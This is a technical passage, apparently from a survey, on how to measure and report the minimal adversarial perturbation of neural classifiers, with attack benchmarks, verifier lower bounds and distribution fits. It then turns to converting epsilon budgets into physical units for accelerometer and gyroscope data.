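1. It approximates the nearest class boundary by a flat surface.
2. It finds the closest point on that surface to the current point, and the closest point to the original input.
3. It moves to a weighted mix of the two, and slightly beyond.
4. If the prediction has changed, it records the distance and moves 10% of the way back towards the original input.

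A short final search then refines the best point. FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it, so it avoids the rounding problem that can stop PGD. But it needs gradients for every class, which makes it slow when there are many classes.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced **FMN**, a form of PGD that adjusts its budget as it runs. FMN first estimates the distance to the boundary with the linear formula, which for the three-weight model already gives the exact answer, 0.2. Each step then moves the perturbation along the gradient and clips it to the current ε. After the first success, FMN shrinks ε by a small percentage whenever the point is adversarial and enlarges it whenever it isn't. These percentages decrease over the run, so ε settles near the distance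 to the boundary. In fourteen L-infinity tests, FMN needed on average between 5 and 34 queries to come within 10% of its result after 1,000 queries. *HO-FMN* (2024) later added an automatic search for the attack's settings.

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with FAB and with the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from an image the model already puts in another class and follows the boundary towards the original. These are the median L-infinity distances on 1,000 MNIST digits, with one group of settings per attack and network:

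| Attack | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network | Network trained for provable robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 0.148 | 0.365 | 0.900 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 0.159 | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| FMN | 0.140 | 0.357 | 0.408 |

No attack is best on all three networks. FAB's median of 0.900 can't be close to the true median, since a budget of 0.5 already lets an attacker turn every digit into the same grey picture. When Pintor and colleagues kept the best of several runs for each digit, FAB's median on the same network fell to 0.421, so the difference reflects only how well they had tuned the attack.

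### Which search to use, and with which software

*AttackBench* ranks attacks by how close they come to the best known result. For each input, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any tested attack found. This is a sound way to combine attacks, since each distance is an upper bound and the smallest is the tightest. An attack scores 100% if it matches that distance on every input and 0% if it finds nothing within the range. The table gives scores for L-infinity attacks, averaged over five CIFAR-10 models:

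| Attack | Score | Backward passes per input | Inputs broken at any distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with search | 97.5% | 755 | 100% |
| Basic iterative method with search | 94.6% | 989 | 99.9% |
| FGSM with search | 62.9% | 20 | 97.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 62.5% | 640 | 86.2% |
| DeepFool | 46.8% | 128 | 98.3% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 32% | 135 | 42.9% |

A binary search around a good fixed-budget attack is therefore at least as good as the specialised methods under this norm, and anyone who already has PGD code can use it. FMN did better on ImageNet, where it ranked third. The last column is a useful check because every attack should succeed on every input when the distance is unlimited.

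The low scores partly reflect the software. The Brendel–Bethge attack had done well when Pintor and colleagues tuned it and chose its starting images, but Cinà and colleagues ran every attack with its default settings. On ImageNet, one library's version of Auto-PGD scored 97% and its inventors' own code scored 39.1%. The library's version used the DLR loss by default, while the inventors' code used cross-entropy. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors in published attack code. A reported minimal epsilon is hard to interpret unless the paper names the library and the loss as well as the attack.

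Captum's *Robustness* module, part of a toolkit for PyTorch models, includes FGSM, PGD and a general search tool called MinParamPerturbation. The user gives the tool an attack, the name of one argument to vary, a minimum, a maximum and a step, and chooses a linear or a binary search. Several details in the documentation affect the result:

- The search excludes the maximum. With a maximum of 0.30 and a step of 0.01, the last budget a linear search tests is 0.29.
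- The tool varies one argument only. Captum's PGD takes the budget and the step size as separate arguments, so the user has to write a short function that sets both from ε.
- Given a batch of inputs, the default search stops when at least one of them breaks. To get a distance for each input, the user has to pass them one at a time.
- If nothing works, the tool returns no value. The analyst has to record the input as a survivor, or it will silently drop out of the results.

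Captum's FGSM and PGD don't clip inputs to a valid range unless the user sets one, and an optional mask restricts the attack to chosen values. With a mask, an analyst could attack only the 384 angular-velocity readings in a UCI-HAR window and measure the smallest epsilon at which that attack succeeds.

### Lower bounds from verifiers and from sampling

A verifier can use binary search with less risk than an attack can. If it proves that no perturbation works at 0.05, then none works at 0.03 either, because the larger box contains the smaller one. However, some queries finish in seconds and others never finish, and an ordinary binary search has to wait for each answer before it can choose the next budget.

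Bosman and colleagues run two verifier queries at once. If the result of one settles the other, they cancel the other and start two new ones. For twelve MNIST networks, they searched a grid of 200 budgets from 0.001 to 0.399, which should take at most 11 queries in total if no more than one goes unanswered. Suppose the critical epsilon is 0.0035. The verifier proves safety at 0.003 and finds an adversarial example at 0.005, so they record 0.003. If a query runs past its one-hour limit, they still record the largest budget proved safe, but the interval between it and the smallest budget with a known adversarial example grows. Time-outs or other failures widened this interval in 61 of 2,301 cases. They were more common on the larger networks tested later, and the largest modern networks are too large for this method.

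Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tried to find upper and lower bounds on the distance for bigger networks. For the upper bound, they took very small PGD steps and stopped as soon as the prediction changed. They had to write this attack themselves because the PGD versions in the library they chose always used the full budget. Long steps made the distances cluster at a few values, so they set the step size to 0.0003. They then ran a second attack, HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's predictions, and kept the smaller distance for each image.

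For the lower bound they used CLEVER, which measures slopes at random points around the input, estimates the steepest slope in the region and divides the model's margin by it. This is the linear formula with an estimated slope in place of the weights. It isn't a proof, because random points can miss the steepest place. The results are for 500 CIFAR-10 images:

| Model | Mean distance from attacks | Mean CLEVER score | Images with CLEVER above the attack's distance | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
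|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | About 15% | 0% |
| Training with random noise and other alterations | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% | 1.4% |

The upper bound worked well. It showed that the second model withstands changes about twice as large as the first does, a difference that is hard to see in accuracy at 8/255 because that budget is far above both means. The CLEVER score failed as a lower bound. For more than half of the second model's images, it was higher than a distance at which an attack had already succeeded, so it must be wrong. The real error rate may be higher, since a score can be below the attack's distance but above the true minimum. Siedel and colleagues suspect that training on random noise had made the model smooth at the kind of points CLEVER samples. They concluded that a reliable lower bound needs a verifier with guarantees.

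### From ten inputs to a histogram

Suppose an analyst attacks ten inputs and searches up to ε = 0.30. The model gets one of them wrong before any attack. Eight break at 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.20, and one survives the whole search. With bins 0.05 wide, the histogram has these bars:

| Minimal successful epsilon | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | 1 |
| Above 0, up to 0.05 | 4 |
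| Above 0.05, up to 0.10 | 2 |
| Above 0.10, up to 0.15 | 1 |
| Above 0.15, up to 0.20 | 1 |
| Above 0.20, up to 0.30 (two bins) | 0 |
| Survived 0.30 | 1 |

The histogram's shape depends on the bins. With a width of 0.10, the first bar holds six inputs and hides the difference between 0.02 and 0.08. With a width of 0.01, no bar holds more than two inputs, and the histogram is mostly gaps. Bins narrower than the search's resolution produce gaps unrelated to the model. A value on the edge between two bins can be counted in either one. Many plotting programs put 0.05 in the upper bin, which would change the bars of four and two inputs to three each.

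An input that the attack fails to fool within the search limit of 0.30 needs its own bar in the histogram. If software records it as 0.30, the histogram shows a spike at the limit, as if the attack had succeeded there. The input's smallest successful epsilon is above 0.30, or the attack failed to find a smaller one. For a robust model, this spike may be the tallest bar, and it moves if the analyst chooses a different limit.

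A cumulative curve avoids the choice of bins. At each ε, it gives the share of all ten inputs that are still correct, which is the robust accuracy under this attack:

| ε | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs still correct | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Robust accuracy | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The curve starts at the accuracy on unaltered inputs and falls by 10 percentage points for each input that breaks. At ε = 0.05, the model still classifies five of the ten inputs correctly: the four that break at 0.08, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.20, and the one the attack never broke. Robust accuracy is therefore 50%. The input that breaks at exactly 0.05 counts as broken. Because the distances are upper bounds, a stronger attack can lower the curve but not raise it. A verifier's lower bounds give a curve below the true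 one, so the true curve lies between the two.

The median for the nine initially correct inputs is the fifth-smallest value, 0.08. The survivor's exact distance doesn't affect it, because the survivor ranks last regardless. Pintor and colleagues instead include every input, counting an initially wrong one as 0 and a survivor as infinity. The median of all ten is then halfway between 0.05 and 0.08, or 0.065.

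A mean requires an actual number for the survivor, and the usual choices give different answers:

| Rule | Inputs in the mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the wrong input and the survivor | 8 | 0.076 |
| Leave out the wrong input, count the survivor as 0.30 | 9 | 0.101 |
| Count the wrong input as 0 and the survivor as the largest distance found, as Siedel and colleagues do | 10 | 0.081 |
| Count the wrong input as 0 and the survivor as 0.30 | 10 | 0.091 |

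The last figure also equals the area under the accuracy curve up to 0.30, which the *AttackBench* scores are based on. Dropping the surviving input is the most misleading choice, because it can reverse a comparison. If better training made only one more input survive, the one that broke at 0.20, the mean over the broken inputs would fall from 0.076 to 0.059, giving the more robust model a worse score. Carlini and Wagner's average of 0.029 for FGSM on CIFAR-10, with random target classes, also covers only the images on which the attack worked. These were 51% of the total, so readers need the success rate to interpret the average.

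## What the measured distributions of epsilon have shown

Measuring a distance for every input takes far more computation than measuring accuracy at one budget, so it is worth doing only if it provides information that accuracy doesn't. Bosman and colleagues tested whether it does in 2025, using a verifier, so their distances are proven lower bounds.

They took twelve fully connected MNIST networks from earlier verification studies, all with ordinary training. The networks' test accuracy ranges from 75.7% to 99.6%. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, dropped any the network misclassified, and searched the grid of 200 budgets described earlier. This gave 1,147 critical epsilons for training images and 1,154 for test images. The searches took about 8,100 hours of processor time, or three and a half hours per value.

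### Rankings that depend on the budget

Two of the twelve networks swap places as the budget grows. The smaller has about 1,000 neurons and the larger about 3,000. Bosman, Münz and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, measured the same two networks on 1,000 training and 1,000 test images, with 100 of each digit in both sets. The table gives the share of initially correct images that stay correct:

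| Images | ε | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 training images | 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
| First 100 training images | 0.04 | 49% | 66% |
| Samples of 1,000 | 0.012 | 94.8% | 93.9% |
| Samples of 1,000 | 0.04 | 40.4% | 71.9% |

In the larger sample, the smaller network's lead at an epsilon of 0.012 falls from seven points to 0.9, which is within sampling error. At 0.04, the larger network leads by more than 30 points. The larger network also misclassifies about 7% of the images before any attack, compared with 2.5% or fewer for the smaller one. Counting these errors as failures, as robust accuracy normally does, raises the smaller network's lead at 0.012 to about five to seven points. The ranking therefore does reverse between the two epsilons, but most of the smaller network's lead at 0.012 comes from its higher accuracy without an attack.

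The larger network also leads a network with six hidden layers at budgets below 0.06, but trails it from 0.08 upwards. It leads the least accurate of the twelve networks at every budget. If a paper reports only one budget, its readers can't tell whether the ranking of two networks would change at another.

A network can also be more robust than another on a typical input but less robust on its most fragile one. The larger network has the highest median critical epsilon of all twelve on the training images, but its lowest value is 0.005, compared with 0.013 for the smaller network.

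Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose in *Robustness Margin* to report a low quantile of the distribution, such as the largest budget at which 95% of the initially correct inputs stay correct. The smaller and larger networks tie by that measure, which fits their nearly equal results at 0.012. The user has to choose a percentage instead of ε, and at 50% the larger network would do clearly better.

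Each of the twelve networks is a single trained copy of its design. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that verified robustness varies greatly between copies trained from different random seeds, so comparing one copy of each design can't establish which design is more robust.

### Training images, test images and other networks

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between training images, which the network had already seen, and test images for any of the twelve networks. They concluded that measuring the training set is enough to analyse a network's robustness.

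The averages still suggest a small difference. The mean critical epsilon is lower on the test images for ten networks, by at most about 11%, and equal for the other two. Every network was tested on the same 100 digits, so those digits may have been slightly harder. But Bosman, Münz and colleagues used ten times as many images and found a significant difference for one of their three networks, so a hundred images per set were probably too few to detect a gap of this size.

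The 2025 study also tested whether the same images are fragile for every network. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the images have the same order of fragility for two networks and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Images | Lowest pair | Average | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Test | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.72 |

Fragility is thus partly a property of the image and partly of the network. Fragility rankings tended to be more similar between networks with similar designs. They were least similar between the smaller and larger networks from the crossing example, on both training and test images. For one other pair, the correlation fell from 0.74 on training images to 0.27 on test images. At the test average of 0.39, an image's rank for one network explains only about 15% of the variation in its rank for another, so a list of one model's fragile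 inputs is a poor guide to another's.

### Log-normal or normal?

If the critical epsilons followed a known curve, an analyst could measure a few inputs and calculate the rest. Bosman and colleagues tested whether the values fit a log-normal distribution, which has no negative values, a long right tail, and logarithms that form a bell curve. The test did not reject this fit for 11 of the 12 networks.

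A log-normal distribution of the smallest successful epsilon is plausible. In the linear approximation, this epsilon is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute slopes, so if the slopes vary log-normally from input to input, it may too. Bosman and colleagues mention earlier evidence that gradients in ordinary networks are close to log-normal, but they leave open whether the two distributions are connected.

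Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) had instead reported normal distributions in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*. They measured epsilon for 100 correctly classified images on each of 34 networks and concluded that all but 9 networks fitted a normal curve. At their stated threshold of 0.05, however, the p-values they list give 12 failures. If every distribution were normal, only about two of the 34 should fail by chance, so either count is too high for normality to be a general rule.

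The two groups also measured different things. Liu and colleagues mostly used a faster, incomplete verifier, which can fail to prove that a safe budget is safe and so gives only a lower bound on the true distance. On a network small enough to check, its non-zero values were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. They couldn't compute exact values for their convolutional networks. The bounds could therefore follow a normal distribution even if the true distances don't.

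Neither result is strong evidence for a particular distribution shape. Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest vertical gap between the measured cumulative curve and the proposed one. At the usual 5% level, it rejects the proposed curve if the gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of images. One of their nine-layer networks has 95 training values, with a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038, so the gap must exceed about 14 percentage points. But a normal curve and a log-normal curve with that mean and standard deviation are never more than about 10 points apart, so the test could easily accept both.

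The log-normal hypothesis did worse on larger samples, failing the test when Bosman and colleagues measured 400 further training images on each of five networks. They argue that the test is too strict for large samples, especially when the values lie on a grid. The grid may explain part of the failure, but a simpler explanation is that the distribution is only approximately log-normal, and 400 images were enough to detect the difference.

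The log-normal approximation can still reduce the number of images a test needs. Kielhöfer and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the budget that 95% of images survive. When they assumed a log-normal shape, they could reliably identify the more robust of two networks from about 100 images. Without that assumption they needed at least 200, because the most fragile 5% of a small sample is very few images (one in a sample of 20). The log-normal estimates also agreed with a reference value from 850 images, but the study tested only three MNIST networks.

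Liu and colleagues wanted the distribution so they could detect suspicious inputs while a model is running. On one convolutional MNIST network, they rejected every input whose proved safe budget was below 0.01. This removed 75% of the misclassified digits, 95% of the FGSM examples made at ε = 0.1 and all of the Carlini–Wagner examples, along with 3% of the valid digits. They recognised that an attacker who knows about the check could look for adversarial examples with larger safe budgets. The method depends on correctly classified inputs having larger safe budgets than misclassified ones, but not on the exact shape of the distribution.

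### Why some inputs fail almost at once

In earlier work, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) measured how much accuracy a model loses as ε grows from very small values. For FGSM and PGD, the drop in accuracy grew as ε to a power between 0.9 and 1.3, so doubling a small budget roughly doubled the number of new errors. They found this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in linear models and deep networks, and even in a network trained on randomly shuffled labels, which gave it no general pattern to learn.

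Cubuk and colleagues explain the linear growth in errors by the gap between the two highest logits. A small attack narrows this gap roughly in proportion to ε, and an error occurs when the gap closes. Suppose 2% of inputs have a gap below 0.1, another 2% have a gap between 0.1 and 0.2, and an attack narrows every gap by 0.5 × ε, with ε in brightness steps. A budget of 0.2 then causes errors on 2% of inputs, and a budget of 0.4 on 4%. Errors grow linearly because the gaps are spread evenly near zero. Cubuk and colleagues derived this even spread for logits drawn independently at random, and found nearly the same pattern in trained networks.

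The exponent changed with the attack, as this account predicts. When one-step FGSM targeted the model's least likely class, the loss grew as ε to a power between 1.8 and 2.5. Very few inputs have a tiny gap between their most and least likely classes, so attacks with a small ε have less effect.

Linear growth implies that the histogram of distances is above zero at a distance of zero, so in a large enough dataset some inputs fail under almost any change. A log-normal curve falls to zero there extremely fast. With the nine-layer network's mean and standard deviation, it puts fewer than one value in a million below 0.005, but the lowest value among that network's 95 training images was 0.003. This mismatch barely affects the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, because one image in 95 moves the cumulative curve by only about one percentage point. However, these few fragile inputs matter most when choosing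 a budget that nearly every input survives.

The linear rule has a limited range too. On ImageNet, Cubuk and colleagues fitted it to ε values below a fifth of one brightness step, whereas 0.012 is about three steps. In the 1,000-image samples, raising ε 3.3-fold, from 0.012 to 0.04, multiplied the share of broken images by 4.6 for the larger network and 11 for the smaller one. Extrapolating the rule from tiny budgets would have badly underestimated the smaller network's errors.

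### Adversarial training and verifier time-outs

Bosman and colleagues retrained two of the MNIST networks, using random-start FGSM at ε = 0.2 and PGD at ε = 0.3. They chose the networks with the lowest and highest median critical epsilon:

| Network | Training | Mean critical epsilon, training images | Accuracy on unaltered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest median | Ordinary | 0.030 | 75.7% |
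| Lowest median | FGSM | 0.188 | 91.0% |
| Lowest median | PGD | 0.270 | 80.2% |
| Highest median | Ordinary | 0.073 | 94.1% |
| Highest median | FGSM | 0.244 | 97.8% |
| Highest median | PGD | 0.290 | 78.2% |

Adversarial training raised critical epsilons across the whole distribution, including those of images that were already robust. But the distribution leaves out images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, so it doesn't show that PGD training lowered the second network's ordinary accuracy by 16 points. A histogram of critical epsilons should include that accuracy.

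On test images, the epsilon distributions of all four adversarially retrained networks failed the test for log-normality, as did those of two convolutional MNIST networks with ordinary training. The study therefore gives little support for assuming a log-normal curve for a robust or convolutional model.

Adversarial training also made verification harder. For the network with the lowest median, the number of queries that hit the one-hour limit rose from 3 to 209 after FGSM training and to 178 after PGD training. Bosman and colleagues then tried networks for CIFAR-10 and for GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, with a faster verifier that runs on graphics processors. An interrupted search in the table is one where a time-out or memory failure left a gap between the largest budget proved safe and the smallest with a known adversarial example:

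| Network | Training | Interrupted searches | Images with no answer at any budget | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, lowest median | Ordinary | 5% | 0% | 0.002 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | PGD | 85% | 0% | 0.029 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | PGD | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | PGD | 30% | 62% | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | PGD | 51% | 47% | 0.046 |

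An average gap of 0.048 is wider than the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or 0.031. For the convolutional traffic-sign networks, the largest budget proved safe was generally zero, which gives no information about how robust they are. The images without any answer may also differ systematically from the rest. Bosman and colleagues did not replace them with images that were easier to verify, because that would have biased the sample, and they excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis. Their firm conclusions therefore cover small networks on handwritten digits.

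They published their software as VERONA, an open-source Python package. The user supplies a network, a set of inputs and a list of budgets. VERONA writes each robustness question in a standard format, passes it to a verifier and uses the answers to search for the critical epsilon. The user can replace the verifier, the inputs or the property to prove without rewriting the rest.

### Measuring a distribution for sensor windows

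All of these distributions describe images, so their shapes and typical values can't be assumed for accelerometers or gyroscopes. The method would work on sensor windows, though. A UCI-HAR window has 1,152 numbers, compared with 784 in an MNIST image, so a verifier may well be able to handle a small fully connected classifier. For larger or convolutional models, an analyst would probably have to rely on attacks, and the histogram would show upper bounds instead of proved safe budgets.

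Windows need to be chosen more carefully than digits. UCI-HAR has about 343 windows per volunteer, so if the file lists them person by person, the first 100 would all come from one volunteer and perhaps only a few activities. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold assumes independent values, but neighbouring windows share half their readings, so 100 overlapping windows contain less information than 100 separate ones. It would be better to draw from many volunteers, leave gaps between the windows and keep some volunteers out of training.

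The activities also need separate histograms. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distributions for different digits often differed significantly within one network, and that one network could be more robust than another on some digits but less robust on others. If sitting windows were misclassified at small budgets and walking windows only at large ones, a pooled histogram would have two peaks, and its median would depend on how long the volunteers had sat. For images of a 9, the distance also often depended strongly on which wrong digit the verifier had to rule out. A fall detector should have a separate histogram for the distance from "fall" to "no fall", because a missed fall can do more harm than a false alarm.

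Some sensor models predict a number, such as a heart rate, so an attack has no class to change. Bosman and colleagues leave such models to future work. One option is to fix a tolerance, such as five beats per minute, and find the smallest epsilon that moves the prediction by more than that. The histogram would then depend on the tolerance as well as the model.

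## Converting an image budget into sensor units

A histogram of critical epsilons for sensor windows shows them in scaled units. An analyst has to convert an epsilon of 0.03 into g or degrees per second to judge whether it is a small or large change. This takes one multiplication, by a factor that depends on how the data was scaled.

### Why the image budgets have the values they do

Goodfellow and colleagues based the panda example's ε of 0.007 on bit depth. The same reasoning applies to sensors, but a sensor's smallest step is much finer. The BMI270, a motion sensor for watches and earbuds, gives acceleration as a 16-bit number. Bosch Sensortec's product page, *Inertial Measurement Unit*, lists a step of 0.06 mg (1 mg is a thousandth of a g). That is about 0.000015 of the sensor's range, while one pixel step is about 0.004 of a pixel's range. Bit depth can't justify an ε of 8/255 for images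 or sensor data, because 8/255 is eight steps even in an image.

The MNIST budgets of 0.25 and 0.3 are reasonable because the digits are nearly black and white. According to *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), the PGD-trained network did little better on MNIST than rounding each pixel to black or white. The same argument would work for an on/off sensor such as a door contact, because rounding removes any change below 0.5, but not for accelerometers and heart monitors, whose readings are continuous.

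Mądry and colleagues chose 8/255, or eight brightness steps, to capture "perceptual similarity between images", but they didn't derive it from experiments with viewers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used half that budget, 4/255, on the same CIFAR-10 images, and 0.005, just over one brightness step, on a subset of ImageNet. They describe the choice of permitted changes as "a domain specific question". They also made CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 0.125, or about 32 steps, and warned that changes this large could alter the true class.

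Few people look at raw accelerometer traces, so visual similarity offers little guidance for sensor data. The requirement behind it still applies, because the change must leave the true label intact. But someone who knows the activity or the illness has to determine how large a change meets that requirement.

### Two conversion formulas

Both common scaling methods subtract a constant from each reading and then divide by another. The subtraction moves the original and the altered reading by the same amount, so it cancels out and only the divisor matters:

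- Min-max scaling to 0–1: physical change = ε × (channel maximum − channel minimum)
- Z-score scaling: physical change = ε × the channel's standard deviation

This example uses ε = 8/255, or 0.0314, and an accelerometer that measures from −2 g to 2 g. A 16-bit converter divides this range into 65,536 levels, or 16,384 per g.

| Scaling | Divisor | 8/255 in g | 8/255 in converter steps |
|---|---|---|---|
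| Min-max to 0–1, full instrument range | 4 g | 0.125 | 2,056 |
| Min-max to 0–1, observed range of −1.0 g to 1.5 g | 2.5 g | 0.078 | 1,285 |
| Min-max to −1 to 1, full instrument range | 2 g | 0.063 | 1,028 |
| Z-score, standard deviation of 0.3 g | 0.3 g | 0.0094 | 154 |

The z-score budget of 0.0094 g is about 13 times smaller than the 0.125 g budget for the full instrument range. A motionless phone lying flat reads 0 g on its horizontal axes. Tilting it by about half a degree can make one of those axes read 0.0094 g, and a reading of 0.125 g takes a tilt of about 7 degrees. To allow only 0.0094 g under full-range min-max scaling, an analyst would have to lower ε from 0.0314 to 0.0024.

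The budget in g also depends on the device's range setting, even when ε stays the same. The BMI270 can be set to measure up to ±2, ±4, ±8 or ±16 g. At ±16 g, min-max scaling by the instrument's range turns 8/255 into 1.0 g, enough for an attacker to make a phone at rest look as if it were in free fall. The budget is 2,056 converter steps at both ±2 g and ±16 g, but each step is eight times wider at ±16 g.

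The same mistake is possible with images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues scaled their image data by its standard deviation, about 0.2 of the pixel range, and tell readers to multiply their training values of ε by 0.2 to compare them with 0-to-1 pixels. Entering 8/255 directly into an attack on such inputs would allow changes of only about 1.6 brightness steps instead of eight, so the network would seem more robust than it is.

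### One epsilon for acceleration and rotation

A gyroscope measures rotation rate, usually in degrees or radians per second. The BMI270's gyroscope can be set to measurement ranges from ±125 to ±2,000 degrees per second. The table uses the ±250 setting and an assumed standard deviation of 30 degrees per second in the training data. The noise and offset figures are typical values from Bosch Sensortec's *BMI270 Datasheet* (2023). The noise is the standard deviation of the readings when the sensor is still, at 50 readings a second.

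| | Acceleration | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument range | ±2 g | ±250°/s |
| 8/255 under full-range min-max scaling | 0.125 g | 15.7°/s |
| 8/255 under z-score scaling | 0.0094 g | 0.94°/s |
| Sensor noise | 0.00075 g | 0.044°/s |
| Min-max budget divided by noise | 167 | 357 |
| Z-score budget divided by noise | 12.5 | 21 |
| Constant offset | ±0.020 g | ±0.5°/s |

An ε of 8/255 allows a change of 0.125 g in an accelerometer channel and 15.7 degrees per second in a gyroscope channel, and these units can't be converted into each other. If an attacker adds the full 15.7 degrees per second to every reading in a 2.56-second window, the readings add up to a false turn of 40 degrees. Under z-score scaling, the same ε produces a false turn of 2.4 degrees.

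Using one ε across z-scored channels can be justified because it permits a change of the same fraction of each channel's standard deviation, but that standard deviation depends on who wore the device and what they did. If the acceleration channel had a standard deviation of 0.02 g in a study of office workers and 0.8 g in a study of runners, an ε of 8/255 would permit changes of up to 0.0006 g in the first study and 0.025 g in the second, which is 40 times as large, even if both studies used the same sensor.

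A better method is to choose a limit for each channel in physical units and divide it by that channel's scaling divisor. Under z-score scaling, limits of 0.01 g for acceleration and 0.5 degrees per second for rotation become 0.033 and 0.017. FGSM then moves each value by its channel's limit. PGD clips the total change in each value to that limit and uses a step size proportional to it.

### Converter steps and the noise floor

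The full-range budget is 2,056 converter steps, compared with eight in an image, but the number of steps depends on the encoding. Bosch Sensortec lists both 16-bit and 24-bit output for a newer sensor, the BMI570. At ±2 g, 24-bit output would turn the 2,056 steps into about 526,000 without changing the physical budget.

The noise floor is a better reference because it doesn't depend on the encoding. At ±2 g, the BMI270's noise of 0.75 mg spans about 12 converter steps, so the last few bits of each reading are mostly noise. For most modern motion sensors, Goodfellow and colleagues' precision criterion should therefore cover any difference no larger than the variation in readings from a device lying still. The two acceleration budgets are 12.5 and 167 times the noise.

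Bosch Sensortec specifies the BMI270's noise figures at room temperature, with the accelerometer set to ±8 g and the gyroscope to ±2,000 degrees per second. The figures also depend on the sampling rate, as shown below. The BMI270 is newer than the phone used for UCI-HAR, so these numbers illustrate the method and don't describe that dataset.

An attack with a budget equal to the noise floor can still defeat a model that handles everyday noise well, because random errors mostly cancel while an attacker's changes add up. For a linear model with 1,152 inputs and equal-sized weights, an attack as large as the noise shifts the score about 34 times (the square root of 1,152) as far as the noise usually does.

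An accelerometer's constant offset can make it read 20 mg too high or too low. This is more than twice the z-score budget of 9.4 mg, so two watches on the same wrist could disagree by more than the attacker is allowed to change. If adding 9.4 mg to every reading on one axis is enough to fool a model, the model could also fail just because its user bought a new watch. For rotation, the same ε gives a budget about twice the typical offset of 0.5 degrees per second.

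An offset shifts every reading on an axis equally, whereas PGD can change each reading differently. So the data sheet gives good reason to expect a model to tolerate a constant shift of 20 mg, but not every pattern of changes up to 20 mg.

The sensor data limit how large a sensible budget can be, much as the uniform grey picture rules out budgets above 0.5 for images. Suppose a sitting window and a standing window differ by at most 0.2 g in every reading. With a budget of 0.1 g, an attacker can change both into the window halfway between them. A classifier gives that window a single label, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

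Half the L-infinity distance between the closest two windows with different labels in a dataset is an upper limit on the budget, because 100% robust accuracy on that dataset is impossible at any larger budget. This limit is usually loose. Two walking windows that start at different points in a stride can be far apart in the L-infinity norm even though they record the same movement, so the distance between windows is a poor guide to how much they differ in meaning.

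### Outliers and channels that hardly vary

Under min-max scaling, one extreme reading can enlarge the budget for every window. If a channel's minimum is −1 g and a dropped phone raises its maximum from 1.5 g to 10 g, the change that 8/255 permits grows from 0.078 g to 0.345 g. An attack at 8/255 will then probably succeed more often, making the model look less robust. Two studies that use the same volunteers and sensor could report different robustness for this reason alone.

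The standard deviation is much less sensitive to a single outlier than the range is. Adding one reading of 10 g to 100,000 readings with a mean of 0.1 g and a standard deviation of 0.3 g raises the standard deviation to only about 0.302 g. Computing the range from, say, the 1st and 99th percentiles also reduces the effect of outliers, but some scaled readings will then fall outside 0 to 1, which complicates clipping.

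Channels that barely vary cause the opposite problem under z-score scaling. If an acceleration channel has a standard deviation of 0.002 g, 8/255 allows a change of about 0.06 mg, which is one converter step at ±2 g and a twelfth of the BMI270's noise. The attack can make almost no physical change to this channel, so if it succeeds there, the model is reacting to noise.

A constant channel has a standard deviation of zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Some software divides by 1 instead, which leaves the channel in its physical units. An ε of 8/255 then permits a change of 0.031 g on a channel that never varied in training. Subtracting the mean left only zeros in this channel during training, so its first-layer weights received no gradient. Unless something else shrank them, such as a penalty on large weights, they still have their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit.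 Dropping the channel or giving it a separate limit is safer.

Scaling each window by its own standard deviation causes the same problem in every channel. A sitting window with a standard deviation of 0.005 g gets a budget of 0.16 mg, while a walking window with 0.3 g gets 9.4 mg, 60 times as much. Sitting windows would look far more robust in a histogram of scaled epsilons than in one in g. The attack code may also treat the window's mean and standard deviation as fixed, but the device would recompute both from the altered readings, so the model would receive a different input from the one the attack tested.

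### Clipping a channel that has no fixed ends

Papernot and colleagues made clipping to the valid input range optional in their library's version of FGSM. With sensor data, leaving clipping off can cause errors, and so can copying the setting used for images.

Suppose a channel was min-max scaled using the training data, and a more vigorous wearer produces a test reading of 1.08. Clipping to 0–1 changes this reading by 0.08, more than twice the budget of 0.0314, before the attack begins. If the model then gives a wrong answer, the error will be attributed to the attack, even though clipping may have caused it. Without clipping, however, PGD can raise a reading of 1.95 g to 2.05 g, which an accelerometer set to ±2 g cannot produce.

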